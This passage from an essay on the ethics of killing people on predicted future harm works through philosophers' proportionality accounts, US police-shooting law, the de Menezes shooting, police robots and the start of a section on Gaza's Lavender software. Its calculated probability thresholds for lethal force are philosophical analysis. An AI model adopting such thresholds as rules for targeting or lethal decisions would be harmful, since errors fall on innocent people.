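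Vallentyne distinguishes being responsible from being culpable. A man who deliberately shoots somebody is responsible for the injury, but he is not culpable if all the evidence available to him indicated that his victim was about to commit mass murder. The paper covers only people who are not culpable. Vallentyne thinks the limits on force against culpable attackers are radically weaker, so someone who knowingly plans a murder would have less protection than the figures below suggest.

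### From ten units to a death

Vallentyne gives no figures for killing. The figures below follow from his definitions, assuming that a death counts as 100 units and that the Agent can only kill or wait.

Suppose the Target has a probability *p* of killing one person. Waiting has a total of 100*p*, and killing him has a total of 100. If he is not responsible, killing him is proportionate only if 100 is no more than 100*p*, so only if he is certain to kill. If he is fully responsible, the limit is 100*p* + 100*p*, or 200*p*, and killing him is proportionate once *p* reaches 50%.

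A 1% chance of killing one person is far below both thresholds. The expected harm of waiting is one unit, so a lesser measure that would remove the risk may harm the Target by up to one unit, or two if he is fully responsible. Two units are a fiftieth of a death, so the permitted measures might include refusing to sell him a gun.

The result changes when more people are at risk. A 1% chance of killing 200 people comes to 200 units, which is more than the total for killing the Target. Killing him is then proportionate even if he is not responsible for anything.

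| People at risk | Lowest probability at which killing is proportionate: Target not responsible | Target fully responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

Every row after the first extends the principle to the defence of others. Vallentyne finds that extension plausible but does not defend it in the paper, where the Agent protects only herself. The extension matters a great deal for small probabilities, because a person who faces a 1% chance of death has only one expected unit at stake. She could never kill in her own defence on a 1% chance unless she faced something far worse than death.

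For Targets who are not responsible, these thresholds are the same as those of the expected-deaths rule, except that Vallentyne also allows killing when the totals are equal. Such close agreement is surprising, because his is a theory of individual rights and the rule only sums deaths. But the expected-deaths rule requires the killing, whereas Vallentyne only permits it, and only in the sense that the Target would have no complaint. Other people might still have one. If the Agent's self-defence would so enrage a surviving attacker that he harmed many others, Vallentyne accepts that she might wrong those others by defending herself.

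The 50% threshold also depends on Vallentyne's choice to raise the limit by 100% of the harm for which the Target is responsible. If he had added three times that harm, the threshold for a single victim would be 25%, and if he had added half of it, the threshold would be 67%. He concedes that he has no compelling argument for 100%, though he finds it more plausible in the abstract than 50% or 300% and thinks it gives better results than 0.00001% or 10,000%. That is a reasonable way to start a philosophical discussion, but an engineer choosing a threshold for a weapon would want a firmer basis.

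### What a 1% chance is a chance of

The probabilities in Vallentyne's principle are objective propensities, meaning real tendencies in the world, and they may differ from what anyone has reason to believe. Vallentyne notes that if determinism is true, every such probability is either zero or one.

Software that predicts violence estimates what share of people with a certain record later attack, say about one in a hundred. That figure could describe two very different groups. In one, every man has a real 1% chance of attacking in ten years' time, while in the other, one man is certain to attack and the other 99 never will. The software would give everyone in both groups the same score.

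Suppose each attack would kill 200 people. A machine that killed everyone in either group would cause 100 deaths and prevent about 200, so the expected-deaths rule permits the killings in both cases. Under Vallentyne's principle, all 100 killings are proportionate in the first group. In the second, 99 of the people killed posed no risk, and Vallentyne rules out harming such people at all to protect others. No one could tell from records of past attacks which group the machine was dealing with.

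If determinism is true, everyone belongs to a group of the second kind, because each person either will attack or will not. Vallentyne's thresholds of 50% or 1% would then never apply. His permission to kill on a small chance therefore depends on determinism being false, a claim about physics and human choice that he openly assumes without defending.

### Two minutes or two years

According to common sense, people may stop an attack that is under way or about to begin, but it is much less clear that they may act against one in the distant future. Vallentyne thinks common sense is wrong. He sees no difference in principle between a person who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes and one who is 90% likely to attack in two years, if they are otherwise the same. If it is permissible to kill the first, he thinks the later date alone does not make it wrong to kill the second.

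Vallentyne considers it far too strict to require a defender in both cases to wait until the attack has begun or is certain, because people may surely defend themselves against a 99% chance of attack, or even a 90% chance. If certainty isn't required, he sees no reason in principle to insist on a high probability, since the size of the harm matters too.

His argument is persuasive when everything else is equal, but it rarely is. As he points out, there are usually more ways to stop an attack that is two years away, and some of them will be less harmful than killing. He also concedes that, because our knowledge is limited, it may be wise in practice to use force only against attacks that are imminent, very likely or already in progress.

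That concession matters more for a machine than for the theory. Suppose again that one of a hundred men will kill 200 people in ten years. Suppose also that police who keep watch would identify him in time in nine cases out of ten and would not mistake anyone else for him. Waiting would then lead to 0.2 expected deaths per man, plus about 0.01 if the police kill every attacker they identify. Killing one of the men today causes one death. So even a strict consequentialist who thinks it doesn't matter when a death occurs would wait, because there will be better evidence in ten years. He would kill early only if the last chance to act came before that evidence.

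Vallentyne's own necessity condition does not always require the Agent to choose the less harmful option. Suppose years of house arrest would harm the Target by ten units and cut his chance of killing 200 people from 1% to 0.1%. That leaves 20 units of expected harm to others, for a total of 30. If he is not responsible, the limit is 30 units, and killing him is disproportionate. If he is fully responsible, the limit is 30 + 200 = 230, so killing him is still proportionate. Killing him also counts as necessary, because house arrest does not protect people quite as well.

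In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan rejects conditions of this kind, which compare only equally effective defences. He imagines a woman under attack by two culpable men. She can kill them both, which gives her a 99% chance of surviving, or disable them harmlessly, which is certain to save her but kills a bystander. The second option is more effective and causes fewer deaths, yet she clearly has to choose the first. McMahan concludes that the necessary option is the one with the best trade-off between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, with harm to a liable person counting for less.

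He also suggests a way to find it, which is to treat the least harmful defence as already chosen and ask whether the extra harm of a more drastic one would be proportionate to the extra protection. Killing the man instead of keeping him under house arrest would prevent a further 0.2 expected deaths. That is too little to justify a killing, even by Vallentyne's figures for a fully responsible Target.

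### A test that marks a small boy

A deeper objection to killing people for what they may do later is that they have not done it yet. McMahan (2018), in *Moral Liability to 'Crime-Preventing Neurointervention'*, discusses medical treatments that might stop convicted child molesters from offending again. He thinks such an offender is liable to restraint because of both his past crime and the significant probability that he will molest a child again unless somebody restrains him.

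McMahan then imagines a test that infallibly identifies people who will molest children unless others restrain or deter them, and supposes that it picks out a small boy. He holds that the boy is not liable to anything, because neither the likelihood nor even the certainty of a future offence makes a person liable. He takes no position on whether restraining the boy when he is older could be justified, but says it would need something like a lesser-evil justification.

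In another version of the case, the boy will grow up to murder one person, and killing him today is the only way to prevent it. Under Vallentyne's principle, killing him is proportionate, even though he is not responsible for the murder because he has made no choice that brings it closer. At a probability of 100%, the totals are equal and the Agent may favour herself. On McMahan's view, the boy keeps his full right to life, and saving one person does not do enough good to override it. If he were going to kill 200 people, a lesser-evil justification might succeed.

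McMahan's verdict on the single murder is much easier to accept. Vallentyne would answer that an innocent person who is going to harm someone is not a bystander, so we may treat him differently. This has some force when a man is falling down a well towards somebody, because his body is already on its way. But the boy is asleep in bed, and he is connected to the victim only by a choice he will make as an adult, when he could be held fully to account for it. Vallentyne accepts that parts of his theory conflict with common sense, and counts this against the theory, though not decisively.

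### The careful driver

McMahan (2005) helps explain why the boy is not liable. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* proposes that a person is liable to defensive killing if he is morally responsible, through an action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. He need not be to blame. In McMahan's example, a driver who keeps his car in good condition and always drives cautiously loses control of it in a freak accident. The car heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up.

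McMahan holds that the driver is liable. He chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people, and the risk has materialised. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident by staying at home, and McMahan admits that the moral difference between them is slight. But one of them must suffer a harm that cannot be split, so he thinks it fairer for the driver to suffer it. If the harm could be split, the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury rather than kill the driver.

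The careful driver becomes liable because his car is about to kill someone. The statistical risk that every driver creates is not enough to make a driver liable. His car carried the same small risk the day before, but nothing went wrong, so there was no unjust threat for which he could be responsible.

McMahan also does not require the responsible act to come shortly before the harm. He imagines an innocent woman who is about to be tortured under new interrogation rules. She cannot reach the torturer, but she can harm an official who earlier supplied dishonest legal arguments for the rules. McMahan thinks the official is liable, even though his act led to her torture only through other people's decisions. A murderer's mother, by contrast, is not liable for having had a child, because that is not the right sort of causal connection. So the boy is not liable because he has done nothing to endanger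 anyone, not because the murder is far off.

An adult who is already planning an attack is a harder case, and McMahan leaves it open. He is inclined to think that a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes to be loaded is liable, although he threatens nobody. If so, a person can be liable for a culpable attempt that was bound to fail. McMahan then asks whether someone who now intends to kill an innocent person in the future is also liable, and whether it matters if the person is already preparing. He is sure that a harmless man who is merely thoroughly nasty is not liable, but he cannot find a principled place to draw the line between these cases.

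Two men with the same 1% score may therefore differ in whether they are liable to be killed. One has the score because of his age, his neighbourhood and his brothers' crimes. The other has bought explosives and written out a plan, but his score is only 1% because men who do this nearly always lose their nerve. McMahan's account gives no ground for holding the first man liable. The second might be liable, but that would depend far more on his intentions and preparations than on his score.

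Many philosophers doubt that even the careful driver is liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar objects that a pedestrian can also foresee that a car might go out of control near her, so it is unclear why the driver should bear all the harm rather than the two of them tossing a coin. Jonathan Quong argues that prudent driving benefits everyone so much that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, so the driver keeps his right not to be killed. The entry also questions McMahan's distinction between the driver and the caller with the rigged phone. Both had only a tiny chance of killing a stranger, and it seems odd that the driver should lose his right to life because his chance was slightly larger.

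### Only if the killing is otherwise inevitable

In *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings*, Montague sets a stricter condition: one may kill a person in defence of others only if it is otherwise inevitable that the person will kill an innocent. He rejects replacing "inevitable" with "highly probable". Suppose an attacker will very probably kill his victim, but the attack would in fact fail whatever the victim did. Montague argues that the victim may not kill the attacker.

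The victim may still be blameless. Like the homeowner who mistook the twin for a murderer, he may have had good evidence for a false belief. In Montague's view, that evidence excuses the killing but does not make it permissible.

The condition can be met before an attack is imminent. Montague describes a man in a tank who will run down his victim as soon as he sees him. A third person has an anti-tank gun but must fire before the attack begins, or it will be too late. The condition is met because the attack is inevitable unless the third person fires. Montague extends the point to a terrorist who makes bombs for others to use. Killing the bomb-maker may be permissible if it is the only way to prevent the deaths that he and the bombers will jointly cause.

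A man with a 1% chance of attacking in ten years fails the condition unless he is the one in a hundred who will attack. The boy marked by the infallible test would satisfy it, but Montague's positive case for killing would not cover him either, because it applies to people who have culpably created a situation in which somebody has to die. The boy has not created such a situation, and the careful driver created one without being culpable.

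Nobody can observe inevitability, so a defender has to act on probabilities, and can say afterwards that she reasonably thought the condition was met. A manufacturer who programs a robot to shoot at a probability of 90% cannot say this of every killing, because he knows in advance that some targets will be false positives. If Montague is right, the manufacturer has to justify the policy itself, not just excuse each mistake.

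### Part liability, part lesser evil

Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, looks for a position between holding the careful driver fully liable and treating him as a bystander. He proposes that a person is liable only to a fraction of the harm she threatens, equal to her degree of responsibility for it. Anyone who wants to harm her more than that must justify the rest as a lesser evil.

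Bazargan supposes, for illustration, that the driver is 5% responsible for the death she is about to cause. She is then liable to no more than someone fully culpable for a harm 5% as bad as death. He compares this to deliberately trying to break somebody's wrist. Nobody is liable to be killed for that, so killing the driver needs a further justification.

Bazargan shows with a rough calculation that an ordinary lesser-evil justification is not strong enough. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 and would lose 60 years of life, and that full culpability makes a person liable to ten times as much harm as she would be without it. The driver is then liable to half (10 × 5%) of what the pedestrian would lose. She is not liable to the other half, which is equivalent to 30 years of life. If a lesser evil has to prevent ten times the harm it causes, killing the driver would have to save 300 years of life,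 but it would save only 60.

Bazargan's solution is to discount the 30 years. The driver bears some responsibility for the fact that someone has to die, and the pedestrian bears none, so her death would be unfair to her in an additional way. He does not say how large the discount should be. On his illustrative figures it would have to be at least 80%, to bring 300 years down to 60, which is a large discount to base on a 5% share of responsibility. Someone who already found the driver's death hard to justify may suspect that the size of the discount was chosen to produce the answer.

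Still, the account handles one problem better than McMahan's does. Suppose several careful drivers lose control at the same time, and each will separately kill the same pedestrian unless the pedestrian kills them all. Almost everyone agrees that the pedestrian may not do so if there are many drivers. If each driver is fully liable, it is hard to see why the number matters. McMahan suggests that killing each driver leaves a residual injustice, because the driver suffers more than her fair share, and that these injustices add up. Bazargan replies that killing someone who is liable to be killed does not treat her unjustly, so there is no injustice to add. On his account, killing the drivers infringes each one's rights, and these infringements accumulate until killing is no longer the lesser evil. The drivers' families are also owed compensation.

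The formula can make people liable to be killed when they threaten many others. Bazargan describes a careful woman who is transporting volatile materials when they start to explode, threatening 20 people. If she is 5% responsible, she is liable to the same harm as someone fully responsible for one death, since 5% of 20 is one. He accepts that she is liable to be killed.

His cases all concern harm that will happen unless someone prevents it, and he does not say what to do about a harm that is only 1% likely. For a person with no responsibility, such as the boy, there is nothing to multiply and no reason for a discount, so the whole killing has to be justified as a lesser evil. If this requires preventing ten expected deaths for every person killed, as Bazargan's illustrative ratio would suggest, a 1% chance is enough only when at least 1,000 people are at risk, compared with 100 under Vallentyne's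 principle.

The four views differ most clearly when the careful driver's car might still miss the pedestrian. Suppose it has a 60% chance of hitting and killing her.

Under Vallentyne's principle, the answer depends on how responsible the driver is. If he is fully responsible, 60% is above the threshold and she may kill him. If he is only 5% responsible and the threshold rises in proportion, it is about 95% and she may not. McMahan would hold him liable if the car is going to hit her. If it is going to miss, he poses no unjust threat, though she could hardly be blamed for thinking he did. Montague would forbid the killing if the car would miss, and his theory doesn't clearly permit it even if the car would hit her, because the driver is not culpable. Bazargan would let her kill a driver who was certain to hit her, but a 40% chance that nobody needs to die makes it considerably harder to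 justify the killing as the lesser evil.

### What a machine would need to know

The expected-deaths rule needs two numbers, the probability of an attack and a count of possible victims. Each of these views also needs other information, most of which a better prediction would not supply.

Vallentyne's principle comes closest to something a machine could calculate. The machine would need to know the chance of an attack, the harm it would do, the Target's degree of responsibility, and everything else that anyone could do in the meantime. It would also need a scale for comparing one person's loss of wellbeing with another's. Vallentyne acknowledges the concern that this requires a lot of information. Small errors would also matter, because with 200 people at risk and a Target who is not responsible, killing is proportionate at a 1% chance of an attack but not at 0.4%. Researchers could distinguish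 these chances by following 1,000 similar people for ten years to see whether about ten or about four attack, but the results would come too late for anyone the machine had to assess at the start.

To apply McMahan's account, a machine would need a record of what the person has done. Its data might include some of this, such as a threat he posted or a weapon he bought. But a purchase matters only if he made it voluntarily and could foresee the danger, and an overall risk score does not separate such acts from facts about his age or his relatives. A designer could build a system that used only a person's own conduct, but it would probably predict less accurately and still not establish whether he would carry out the attack.

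Montague's condition depends on what would happen if the machine did nothing. No sensor can measure this, so a designer could at most choose a probability at which it is reasonable to believe that the condition is met, and accept responsibility for the errors. Bazargan's account requires somewhat less precision, because he thinks responsibility can be measured only coarsely, perhaps in steps of 5% or 10%. But it also requires a figure for the victim's responsibility. If the pedestrian knew that the street was dangerous and crossed it anyway to buy ice cream, the difference in responsibility between her and the driver may be so slight that a third party must not intervene. A robot deciding whether to intervene would therefore need to know why she was crossing.

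Vallentyne thinks that targeted killing by a state is not wrong in principle. But he very much doubts that it is permissible in the real world, because he accepts a near-absolute ban on harming innocent bystanders. He also leaves open how often a state official could justifiably believe that a particular killing is permissible.

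## Police shootings: how probable must the threat be?

American law already lets police officers kill people because of what they might do next. The main limit comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, answered a burglary call and saw Edward Garner, who had taken a purse and ten dollars, run across a back yard to a six-foot fence. Hymon saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head.

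Tennessee allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled. The Court held it unconstitutional to use deadly force under this law against a suspect who was unarmed and not dangerous. An officer may use deadly force to stop an escape only if nothing less will do and he has probable cause to believe there is a significant danger that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone. He must also give a warning where feasible. Probable cause to believe that the suspect has committed a violent crime can be enough, so past conduct serves as evidence of future danger.

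In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court said that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. An article in The Bulwark argues that the wording in *Garner* does little to restrict police, because it doesn't explain how an officer could tell in an instant whether a suspect was dangerous. Anyone who programmed a robot to follow the rule would have to choose a percentage.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) changed which facts courts consider when judging a police shooting. Roberto Felix, a police officer, stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and fired two shots inside, although he could not see into the car. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because an officer clinging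 to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. Courts must also look at what happened earlier, which can help either side. A driver spinning his wheels looks like he is starting another dangerous escape if he has just led police on a five-minute chase at 100 miles an hour, but the same movement might look harmless after a calm conversation about a driving licence.

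But the Court did not decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself. Felix put himself at much greater risk by jumping onto the car as Barnes drove off. A robot that calculated probabilities only at the moment of firing could similarly make a shooting permissible by first putting someone in danger. Holding back can also be dangerous, as Justice Kavanaugh stressed in a separate opinion. A driver who gets away may hurt someone, and police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022.

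The international standard is stricter. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990), which are not a treaty, allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Stopping an escape is not enough by itself. But the principles do not specify how probable the danger to life must be.

### Is a probable threat enough?

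The philosopher Christian Coons has proposed the more definite standard that officers should shoot only when a threat is probable. In a draft quoted in Daily Nous' *How Many Police Shootings Are Too Many?* (2014), he argues that if officers judge threats fairly reliably, no more than half of their shootings under this standard should be tragic mistakes. If they cannot, he thinks they should not use lethal force at all.

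*How Many Police Shootings Are Tragic Mistakes?* (Coons, 2018) estimates that about three in four killings by American police were mistakes. Witnesses and police often disagree about individual shootings, so Coons works from the numbers of police and civilians who kill each other. Richard Yetter Chappell explains the calculation in *Police Shootings* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2019). Police killed about 600 people a year, and about 30 officers a year died in the line of duty. If attackers and officers were equally likely to fire the first lethal shot, 30 dead officers would imply about 60 real attackers. Coons raises that estimate because police have body armour and shoot better, but it stays below 150. That leaves about 450 people who posed no mortal threat.

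This estimate depends heavily on how often attackers kill the officer. *Defensive Killing by Police* (Page 2023) cites higher counts of about 58 officers killed and nearly 1,000 people shot dead by police each year. Suppose an attacker kills an officer one time in five and the police kill him the other four times. Then 58 dead officers imply 290 attackers, and about three-quarters of the people police shot dead were not attackers. If attackers kill the officer one time in ten, that share falls to about half. If they do so one time in twenty, the people police shot dead could all have been attackers.

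Page also reports that 6.4% of the people in a *Washington Post* count of fatal police shootings were unarmed, while 59% had a gun. These figures make three in four look like a rough guess, but they don't refute Coons, because many Americans carry guns legally and having a gun doesn't mean someone is about to use it.

Chappell mainly objects to Coons's proposed standard, which Coons claims minimises killings while valuing police and civilian lives equally. Chappell asks us to imagine police who almost always survive attempts to kill them. Such an officer could wait for better evidence at almost no risk, so if he shot someone who had a 49% chance of being innocent, he would be valuing that person's life far too little. Real police are more vulnerable, but Coons's own estimate assumes that they usually win these confrontations. Chappell concludes that the right standard might be closer to proof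 beyond a reasonable doubt.

He suggests choosing whichever standard makes the number of police deaths equal to the number of tragic mistakes. That would not generally minimise deaths. Suppose officers meet 100 people who are each 95% likely to be attackers and 20 who are each 50% likely, and one in ten unstopped attacks kills an officer. Shooting only the first group leads to five mistakes and one police death. To make the two numbers equal, officers would have to hold their fire against about 28 people in the first group, and the combined total would rise from six to about seven.

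### Calculating the threshold

Neither philosopher gives a formula, but a short calculation shows why they disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an attacker, *q* the chance that his attack succeeds if nobody stops it, and *n* the number of people it would then kill. Count only the deaths of innocent people, including officers. Shooting causes 1 − *p* expected deaths, because that is the chance that the person is innocent. Waiting causes *pqn*. Shooting is therefore better when *pqn* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

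*p* > 1 / (1 + *qn*).

The last column below counts the attacker's life equally with everyone else's, as the expected-deaths rule does. It assumes that he would survive if the police waited. Shooting then always adds one death, so *p* must exceed 1/*qn*.

| Situation | Threshold if only innocent deaths count | Threshold if the attacker's life counts too |
|---|---|---|
| One possible victim, attack certain to kill (*q* = 1, *n* = 1) | 50% | Never shoot |
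| One possible victim, attack kills one time in ten (*q* = 0.1, *n* = 1) | 91% | Never shoot |
| Ten possible victims, attack certain to kill (*q* = 1, *n* = 10) | 9% | 10% |

Coons's standard is correct in the first case, where the officer will certainly die if he fails to stop a real attacker. Chappell's objection applies to the second. When a reader of Philosophy, et cetera questioned his example, Chappell described an attacker with less than a 1% chance of success, for which the threshold would be about 99%. So an officer in body armour behind a car door should need much stronger evidence before shooting than one standing in the open.

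Counting the attacker's life makes a large difference when there is one possible victim. As in the grenade case, killing him cannot lower the number of expected deaths, so the rule would forbid most ordinary self-defence. With ten possible victims, counting his life hardly changes the result. If he is a suicide bomber who is certain to succeed, he will die whether or not the police shoot, so the threshold goes back to 9%.

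Officers might also give extra weight to their own lives, on grounds of self-interest, or to civilians' lives, because their job is to protect and serve. Chappell considers both possibilities and thinks any extra weight should be limited. In the first case in the table, an officer who counted his own life double would shoot at a 33% probability of a threat, and one who counted an innocent civilian's life double would wait until 67%.

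The formula also divides everyone into attackers and innocent people, which Chappell admits is too simple. He thinks an officer may shoot someone who threatens to kill him with a gun that is probably fake, because the person gave up the usual protection by making the threat. Page takes a similar view of a bank robber who has shot a teller, ignores an order to freeze, and moves his hands towards his waistband. His hands may have dropped by accident as he raised them, but she argues that he has lost his claim to be treated as innocent when police decide who should bear the risk. If his life counted half as much as an officer's, the threshold in the first case would fall from 50% to 33%.

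Page thinks the case for shooting is extremely weak when a person has not committed a violent crime and only makes an ambiguous movement, such as reaching into a car's glove compartment. Police trainers answer that "action beats reaction". Even an officer with his gun drawn takes longer to notice an attack and fire than the attacker takes to shoot, so waiting to see a weapon raises *q*.

Officers may also estimate *p* poorly, and a carefully chosen threshold does little good if they cannot tell whether *p* is above it. In an experiment that Page describes, 307 officers watched videos of a staged burglary, mugging or robbery in which an actor, in bad light, turned and reached into his or her clothing. Some actors pulled out a weapon, others a wallet or phone, and others nothing. The officers shot 38% of the unarmed actors.

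### A man mistaken for a bomber

In July 2005, the day after a failed bomb attack in London, police killed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, at an Underground station. They had been watching an address on Scotia Road for a terrorist suspect, Hussain Osman, when de Menezes came out. Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, explains that suspected suicide bombers are an especially hard problem for police because a bomber could kill dozens or hundreds of people at once, a warning might make him set off the bomb, and police may not know whether a suspect has a bomb until it is too late.

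The threshold falls as the number of possible victims rises, to 9% if ten people are at risk and 2% if fifty are. If everyone the police shot had exactly a 9% chance of being an attacker, about ten in every eleven would be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that officers thought there was a 40% chance that de Menezes was Osman, and a 25% chance that, if he was, he was about to set off a bomb. The chance of an attack would then be 10%, which is above the threshold for shooting him if ten people were nearby.

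Miller identifies three main failures. The surveillance team did not establish whether the man was Osman, or clearly report that they were unsure. Their commander, Cressida Dick, did not make sure officers stopped him before he reached the station. The two officers who shot him had no good evidence that he was carrying a bomb. Miller adds that these errors do not automatically make anyone morally culpable.

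The formula's second failure is that it ignores the option of stopping the man on the street. Miller thinks the man would have endangered at most himself, the arresting officers and perhaps one or two passers-by there. If three people were at risk, the threshold would have been 25%, and a 10% suspicion would have been far too low to justify shooting him. In the station the same suspicion was enough, although the evidence against him was no better. He would have borne the consequences of the police letting the number of possible victims rise.

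The officers who fired also had to rely on what other officers told them. London police had a policy called Kratos, which allowed lethal force against a known suicide bomber, but Dick had not declared this a Kratos operation. Miller discusses the possibility that the firearms officers believed it was one in practice, although their testimony contradicts this. A doubtful identification can easily start to sound certain as it passes from one person to another. Software could at least pass on a 40% estimate unchanged, but the estimate's accuracy would still depend on the surveillance.

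Miller also asks whether the shooting would have been justified if the man had been Osman but had not been carrying a bomb. He thinks it matters a great deal in police work whether an attack is imminent. A rule that lets police shoot a would-be bomber on sight, whatever he is carrying, treats him as an enemy soldier.

### When the police send a robot

In July 2016 Micah Xavier Johnson shot twelve police officers in Dallas, killing five, and then took cover in a garage. He told negotiators he would kill more. The police attached a bomb to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot to him and detonated the bomb, killing him. Their chief, David Brown, said other options would have put officers in grave danger.

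*On Robot-delivered Bombs* (Scherer, 2016) notes that a person controlled all of the robot's significant movements, so it was not autonomous. Scherer sees no legal difference between detonating the bomb and firing a sniper's rifle. He thinks the killing was fairly reasonable, and that police policies on lethal force should be the same whether officers use it in person or remotely.

Nobody doubted that Johnson was an attacker, so *p* was close to one. It was less clear who would have died if the police had not killed him. Several officers might have been killed trying to arrest him, but perhaps nobody would have died if the police could have kept everybody out of range until he gave up. A robot that can carry a bomb can also carry a camera or a telephone, so having one makes waiting safer too.

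Scherer expects that police may use lethal force too readily when it puts none of their own people in danger, which is a familiar worry about military drones. But Scherer also expects an officer in a control room to be less likely to panic and shoot someone out of fear.

Under the same policy, the formula gives a different threshold when no officer is present. Suppose a man in an empty car park reaches for his waistband in front of a robot. Even if he has a gun, he can only destroy the robot. Nobody is in danger, so *n* is zero and the threshold is 100%. Page cites a finding by the legal scholar Franklin Zimring that in over 95% of police killings, officers used lethal force to protect police lives. In those encounters where a robot could have taken the officers' place, that reason for shooting would not have applied.

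A robot can also wait to see whether the man pulls out a phone or a gun, while an officer who waits may be killed. That advantage is much smaller if the man is standing beside a hostage, because waiting puts her at risk. The robot could then be justified in shooting, but only to protect her.

In *Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court reconsidered the common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon, partly because weapons had changed. The rule dated from a time when officers usually had to kill hand to hand, at some risk to themselves. Handguns let them kill from a distance, which made the rule much harsher in practice. Remote-controlled robots could similarly make a rule harsher if officers developed it for situations in which they might be shot.

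San Francisco debated such a rule in 2022. Its police department wanted permission to use robots to deliver explosives in extreme cases, but had no plans to fit them with guns. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to allow this if a senior officer approved and other tactics had failed or would not work. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

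The proposal allowed a robot to kill when an imminent risk to the lives of officers or the public outweighed any other option. Counting the risk to officers makes sense if they are pinned down or have to rescue someone. But if they are in danger only because they plan to go in, they should first have to explain why they cannot stay outside.

### Does a riskier killing wrong the victim more?

The formula counts every innocent death equally. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse when he seemed likely to be innocent than when he seemed almost certain to be an attacker.

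Lazar imagines Allie, a demolition worker who hears on the radio that a sniper is firing at a rally. She sees Bruce on top of a building, apparently aiming a rifle, and blows the building up. Bruce was holding a camera. In one version, she has heard on the radio which building the sniper is on and has checked through a telescope, so she is 99% sure that Bruce is the sniper. In the other, she can see him only dimly and thinks there is a 20% chance that he is. She violates Bruce's right to life in both versions, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more seriously in the second.

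One reason is that Allie shows Bruce less respect. Acting on a 20% chance means accepting an 80% chance of killing an innocent man, which suggests that his life matters little to her. The other reason is security, by which Lazar means being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. If Allie will kill on weak evidence, Bruce is safe from her only if nothing about him happens to look suspicious.

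One objection is that the risk makes Allie more blameworthy but does not make the killing worse. Lazar replies that a person can do wrong without being blameworthy. If Allie was reckless because someone had secretly drugged her, she might be blameless, but she would still have treated Bruce's life as worth very little. He adds that the loss of security is a further harm to Bruce, even if Allie is blameless. This point is less convincing when Bruce is killed, since it is hard to see how much his insecurity adds to the loss of his life.

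Lazar illustrates the difference with a scale on which intentionally killing an innocent person has a value of −100 if the killer was certain that he was innocent, and −50 if she was certain that he was liable. For simplicity, he uses a straight line between the two, though he thinks the wrong grows faster as innocence becomes more likely. At a 50% chance of innocence, killing a target who is in fact innocent counts as −75, and the expected value is half of that, −37.5. Without the adjustment for the killer's certainty, it would be half of −100, or −50.

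To add this to the formula, someone has to decide how much these killings count relative to a death that the police fail to prevent. Suppose the least risky killing of an innocent person counts as one such death and the riskiest as two. The threshold then rises from 50% to 59% in the first case in the table, from 91% to 92% in the second, and from 9% to 16% in the third. The third rises most in proportion because police in that case would be shooting people who are probably innocent. A 10% suspicion of de Menezes would no longer be enough to justify shooting him with ten people at risk, though it still would be with fifty.

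But Lazar's scale could also count the riskiest killing as one death and the least risky as half, which would lower all three thresholds. His argument gives a reason to treat killings on weak evidence as worse than killings on strong evidence, but it does not establish how bad either is compared with letting somebody die.

The argument is also difficult to apply to a robot. Lazar uses the killer's own sincere estimate of the risk because he wants to know what her act reveals about her attitude to the victim. If a robot has no attitudes, any disrespect must come from the people who chose its threshold.

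Lazar tentatively judges Allie's act by the risk she knowingly took, even if she would have accepted a greater one. If she faced a 1% risk of killing an innocent person but would have gone ahead at 80%, he thinks her willingness to take the greater risk reflects on her character rather than her act. The designers of a robot cannot use this defence so easily. If they program it to shoot anyone with at least a 9% chance of being an attacker, accepting a risk of up to 91% of killing an innocent person is part of their act. The first innocent man it kills may have looked 95% likely to attack, but the designers had already exposed everyone who meets the robot to being shot on a 9% suspicion.

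## Lavender in Gaza and the boat strikes: killing on estimates

Two recent military campaigns have killed people on the basis of estimates. In the first weeks of its war in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used software called Lavender to choose suspected fighters to bomb. Since September 2025, the United States has been blowing up boats that it says are smuggling drugs. Israeli officers authorised the bombings and American commanders order the boat strikes, so neither campaign relied on a fully autonomous weapon. But each put one part of the argument from expected deaths into practice. Lavender estimated who was dangerous, and President Trump has defended the boat strikes by comparing the number of people they kill with the number they supposedly save.

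### Twenty seconds per target

The main account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by an initial, so outsiders cannot easily check what they told him.

According to these officers, Lavender was meant to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including those of low rank. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. The army did not necessarily bomb all of them.

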